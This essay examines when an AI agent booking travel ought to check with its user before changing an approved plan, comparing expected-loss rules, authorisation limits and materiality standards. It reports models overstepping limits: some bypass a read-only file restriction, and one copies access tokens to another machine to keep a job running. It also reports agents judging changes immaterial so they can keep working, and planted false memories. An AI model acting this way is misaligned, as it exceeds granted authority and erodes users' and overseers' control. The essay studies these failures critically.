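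In decision theory, the value of information is how much an answer can improve a decision, and p × L is a simple case of it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built agents that use the general version. For each possible question, a language model estimates how likely each answer is and how much it would improve the final choice. The agent asks only if the gain exceeds a set penalty for asking. In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 settings. The models were older (GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the researchers chose the penalty instead of measuring how much a question bothered anyone.

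### What the calculation leaves out

The rule converts every loss into an amount of money, which is wrong for some of what a user cares about. If she has told the agent not to read her private messages, it doesn't gain permission by calculating that she would lose only $2. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) argue in *Proactive Service Agents* that authorisation has to be a hard limit, because a large enough benefit could outweigh any penalty for acting without it. In their framework, an agent that doesn't know whether it has permission can't act, but it can still ask. The agent should therefore first check whether the user has authorised this kind of change, and apply p × L only if she has.

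Irreversible harm needs separate treatment too. Suppose moving a flight creates a 1 in 1,000 chance that the user will miss a hearing about the custody of her child. Under the rule, the agent would ask only if someone valued the hearing at more than $5,000. Tang and colleagues instead limit the probability of severe loss, regardless of the average loss. If the developer sets that limit at 1 in 10,000 for such harms, the agent can't move the flight on its own.

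Some effects of a plan also remain after the plan changes. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an agent that shares a user's address with one restaurant, fails to get a table and tries another. The first restaurant still has the address after the agent switches.

L also covers only the user's own loss, unless someone defines it more broadly. Cancelling a dinner for ten at the last minute may suit the user but cost the restaurant an evening's income.

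The rule also leaves out who bears the losses. If the agent books the distant hotel for 100 travellers who have said nothing about walking, four of them lose $100 each, or $400 in total. Asking all 100 would cost $500, so under the rule the agent books without asking. But if those four are mostly people who walk with difficulty, that group bears most of the losses on trip after trip for everyone else's convenience. The developer could correct this by giving extra weight to losses that fall repeatedly on one group, though no formula determines how much.

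These gaps could grow as agents become more capable. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes a warning from the computer scientist Stuart Russell that a system will often push whatever its objective leaves out to an extreme value. An agent that counted only money might learn to pick substitutes that add no expense but deprive users of sleep.

An answer can also be useful on later trips, which the simple rule doesn't account for. Tang and colleagues point out that a system that stays silent can't observe whether the user needed its help. Similarly, an agent that never asks about walking distances may go on believing that only 4% of users mind them.

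### Can knowing the user remove a question?

Knowledge of the user can only add reasons to ask under the two-limb test, but it can also remove them under the p × L rule. Suppose a question costs $5, the replacement hotel costs $50 more, and 20% of travellers would object. Then p × L is $10, and the agent should ask. If this user has said that her employer pays for any hotel under $300, p might fall to 2% and p × L to $1, so the agent should not ask.

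There is a strong argument for letting the agent stay quiet about a change that would matter to a reasonable person but not to the principal who approved the plan. It makes little sense to interrupt her about other people's concerns, and each unnecessary question makes her a little more likely to approve the next one without reading it. Patients can decline to hear about risks, and principals can tell human agents what not to report.

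On the other side, she sees an unnecessary question and can complain about it, but she may never find out about a question the agent should have asked. The agent's evidence for skipping a question may also be outdated or false. *CAPTURE* (2026) deals with agents that must distinguish a real change in a user's preferences from a false memory that someone has planted. A planted note that she accepts all price rises could cost her a lot of money, while one that she hates them would mostly lead to extra questions. The paper's formal analysis also shows that asking can help when the stored record is doubtful, because her answer gives the agent information it could not get from the record. The benefit depends on how accurately she answers.

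Much depends on how the agent came to believe that she doesn't mind. If she says, "Any hotel within two kilometres is fine, don't check with me", she has widened the plan she approved, and the agent can rely on that. But it should read her words in context. If a traveller says during a conversation about wallpaper that she doesn't care where she sleeps, she hasn't agreed to a dormitory. Lim and Neo's judge is similarly more lenient when a permissive instruction plausibly covers what the agent did, but it never treats such an instruction as covering destructive or external actions that the instruction doesn't name.

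A user's habit of approving changes is much weaker evidence. A user who objects to one change in ten still has a 12% chance of approving 20 in a row (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12), assuming she read every request and the changes were alike. If none of the 20 involved a longer walk, her approvals are little evidence about this one. Under Tang and colleagues' framework, the agent can update its beliefs about her based on past acceptance, but it needs a verified act of consent to change what it is allowed to do.

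The agent could largely satisfy both arguments by asking her, after several approvals, whether she wants it to stop checking with her about hotel changes of less than a kilometre. If she agrees, she has waived those questions herself, and she can change her mind later. Until she agrees, her past approvals might justify booking a refundable room before telling her, as long as the swap is within the plan she approved. Even if she doesn't want questions, she may still want to know where she is sleeping, so the agent should keep telling her about changes unless she declines that as well.

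### Concerns the agent could miss or dismiss

Suppose the new hotel is on the street where the user once had a serious car accident. She avoids the street and has never told anyone why. Under the reasonable-person standard and the two-limb test, the change is immaterial and the agent may book. Under the subjective standard the change is material, but the agent couldn't have known and isn't to blame. Only the subjective standard counts the booking as a mistake, which gives the agent a reason afterwards to help her change hotels and to remember the street. If the agent sends her the address while she can still cancel, she is reasonably well protected under all three standards.

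The case is harder if the evidence is an old email. Suppose the user complained to a hotel two years ago about the long walk from the station, and the agent has access to her inbox. Under the subjective standard, the email matters wherever it is. Under the reasonable-person standard, it is irrelevant unless her difficulty counts as part of her position. Under the two-limb test, it matters only if the agent should have found it. If she gave the agent access to her inbox so that it could plan trips, it should look for her complaints to hotels, but not for a letter from her surgeon.

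The agent also has to decide how long to search before it asks. In Wang and colleagues' model, each failed search makes it less likely that the answer is there. Suppose there is a 50% chance that her emails reveal how far she will walk, and a single search has a 60% chance of finding the answer if it exists. The first search then has a 30% chance of success. If it fails, the next has a 17% chance, and if that fails too, the third has only 8%. The agent should probably give up after a search or two and ask her. Wang and colleagues assume that whatever a search finds is correct, but her hip may have healed since she complained about it two years ago, so the agent would be wise to check if the room is non-refundable.

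Suppose the user has told the agent she won't sleep in an odd-numbered room, and the only room left is 311. Few people would share this concern, so under the reasonable-person standard the agent could book the room without comment. Under the other two standards it has to ask. Asking seems right, since it is her money and her sleep, and the agent can tell her that an even-numbered room elsewhere costs $40 more. Her preference would deserve less respect if honouring it wronged someone else. If she refused drivers of a particular race, she would object to a change of driver, but that wouldn't oblige the agent to find one she preferred.

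### Breaking a limit for the user's benefit

Suppose a traveller has ruled out flights before nine in the morning, and the agent finds one at 8.40 that saves her $600. If a change is material only when the user would object to it, this one looks immaterial under the subjective standard, because she would very probably be delighted. It also looks immaterial under the reasonable-person standard, because most reasonable travellers would be pleased. Even the p × L rule could favour booking without asking, since a 4% chance of a $100 loss is too small to justify asking her.

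The agent should still ask. She kept this decision for herself when she set the limit. If an agent can cross a limit whenever it predicts that she will be pleased, the limit doesn't protect her when the prediction is wrong, which is when she needs it. Lim and Neo's judge gives an agent no credit for a good result, and crossing a stated limit normally scores at least 8 out of 10 for overreach. Asking is also a small inconvenience compared with $600. If she doesn't answer before the fare expires, the agent should not book it.

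Current models differ in how they treat explicit limits. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the agent needs to edit a file that turns out to be read-only. All three models they tested sometimes bypassed this restriction. When they added a written instruction not to, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped entirely, but Kimi K3 still sometimes bypassed it.

### Many small changes

An agent can stay below the threshold for asking at every step and still end up with a very different trip. Suppose it makes ten changes, and each has a 4% chance of bothering the user and would cost her $100 if it did. Each change has an expected loss of $4, so none alone justifies a question that costs her $5. But the expected loss from all ten is $40, so one message covering them is well worth sending. If the chances are independent, she has about a 34% chance of objecting to at least one change. The real loss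 could be larger, because changes can make each other worse, as when a later arrival means she has to walk the extra kilometre in the dark.

Under all three standards, the agent should therefore judge the total change from the plan she approved. The number of steps matters less, because *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that several tool calls can carry out one decision the user has already approved. For example, the agent can pay a deposit, enter her name and confirm a booking without changing the plan.

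How an agent presents accumulated changes affects whether people notice a problem. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 people to approve or refuse actions that an agent proposed. In one scenario, the user had allowed the agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copied raw invoice data into a file and later asked to send the auditor that file, a request that looked harmless without the history. People approved 55% of the unsafe actions when they saw an ordinary approval request, 32.5% when they saw a full log of earlier steps, and 24.2% when the display also spelled out the combined effect. The difference between the last two could be due to chance, and people who saw the combined effect approved slightly fewer harmless requests than those who saw the ordinary request. Still, for the ten travel changes,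 "you will arrive at 11 p.m. and walk a kilometre" is probably a better message than a list of ten edits.

### When the approver isn't the traveller

Suppose a company's travel manager approves a trip for an employee who walks with difficulty. The manager is the principal, and the kilometre makes no difference to him. If the agent considers only whether the manager would withdraw his approval, p may be close to zero even though the employee will have a miserable week.

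A reasonable manager would want to know about a hotel that an employee can't easily reach, so the reasonable-person standard protects the employee better here than a subjective standard based only on the manager's view. The two-limb test gives the same protection through its reasonable-person limb. But that limb works only if the employee's condition counts as part of the situation, and the agent may not know about the condition because it has only spoken to the manager.

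The agent could include the employee's loss in L and consult both people, since only the employee can say whether a kilometre is too far and only the manager can approve the extra cost of a closer hotel. OpenAI told its models to choose approaches that cause little disruption to non-users as well as users, which supports counting the employee's loss but doesn't settle what to do if the manager refuses to pay. The agent has no authority to overrule him, but it can tell him plainly how the cheaper hotel would affect her. It shouldn't tell her that the cheaper hotel is the only one available.

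### When "immaterial" is the convenient answer

If an agent's training rewarded finishing jobs, it may be biased towards judging changes immaterial, because that judgement lets it continue. Lim and Neo cite OpenAI's report that its GPT-5.6 Sol model sometimes went beyond what a user had authorised in order to keep a task running. In one case, a user had asked the model only to keep a job going, and when the job stalled, the model copied access tokens to another machine to restart it.

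The p × L rule is vulnerable to this because the agent supplies the numbers. In the hotel example, the agent asks the user if it estimates p at 6% but not if it estimates p at 4%, and nobody could tell from a single booking which estimate was right. The subjective standard makes the problem worse because "this particular user wouldn't mind" is a convenient claim that outsiders can't easily check. This is also a reason to be careful about letting the agent skip questions under the two-limb test because of what it knows about the user. The reasonable-person standard has an advantage here because someone who has never met the user can dispute the agent's judgement.

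Developers can also leave less to the agent's judgement. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) describes a workflow in which the agent must review its adjustments before reporting to the user if it has made a material one or if any tool has failed. The second trigger is more reliable, because an agent that switches hotels can persuade itself that the change is trivial more easily than it can deny that the first booking failed.

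A developer could also test the estimates by having the agent ask users about a small random sample of the changes it considers immaterial. If the agent puts p at 4% for 1,000 such changes and users object to 150 of them, its estimates are far too low. The questions would annoy a few people who didn't need them, but without them the developer would hear only from users who noticed a change themselves.
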